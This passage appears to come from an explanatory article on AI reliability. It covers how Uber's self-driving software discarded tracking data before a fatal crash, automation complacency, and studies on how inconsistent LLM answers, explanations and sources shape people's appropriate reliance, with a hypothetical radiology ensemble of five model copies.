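After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. The crash shows how a system can throw away useful information when its outputs are inconsistent, and then hand over to a person who has no time to act. The NTSB found that the original design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the training data may still have included them, so the crash isn't clear evidence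 of how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### How people respond to inconsistent answers

The NTSB called the operator's long periods of distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. Visible inconsistencies might make users more careful. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 252 people, who read one or more passages that a language model had written in response to a question. When the passages contradicted each other, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The improvement was clearest for people who read two passages rather than three, so showing more answers doesn't necessarily help more.

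Lower trust is useful only if it leads people to reject wrong answers and still accept right ones. Researchers call this *appropriate reliance*. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects it in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model provided sources.

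B could show radiologists how the five copies voted. A three-to-two split would give them a reason to look more closely. But on most of the scans that the installed copy gets wrong, all five copies would vote for the same wrong answer, and seeing this could make the radiologists less likely to question it.
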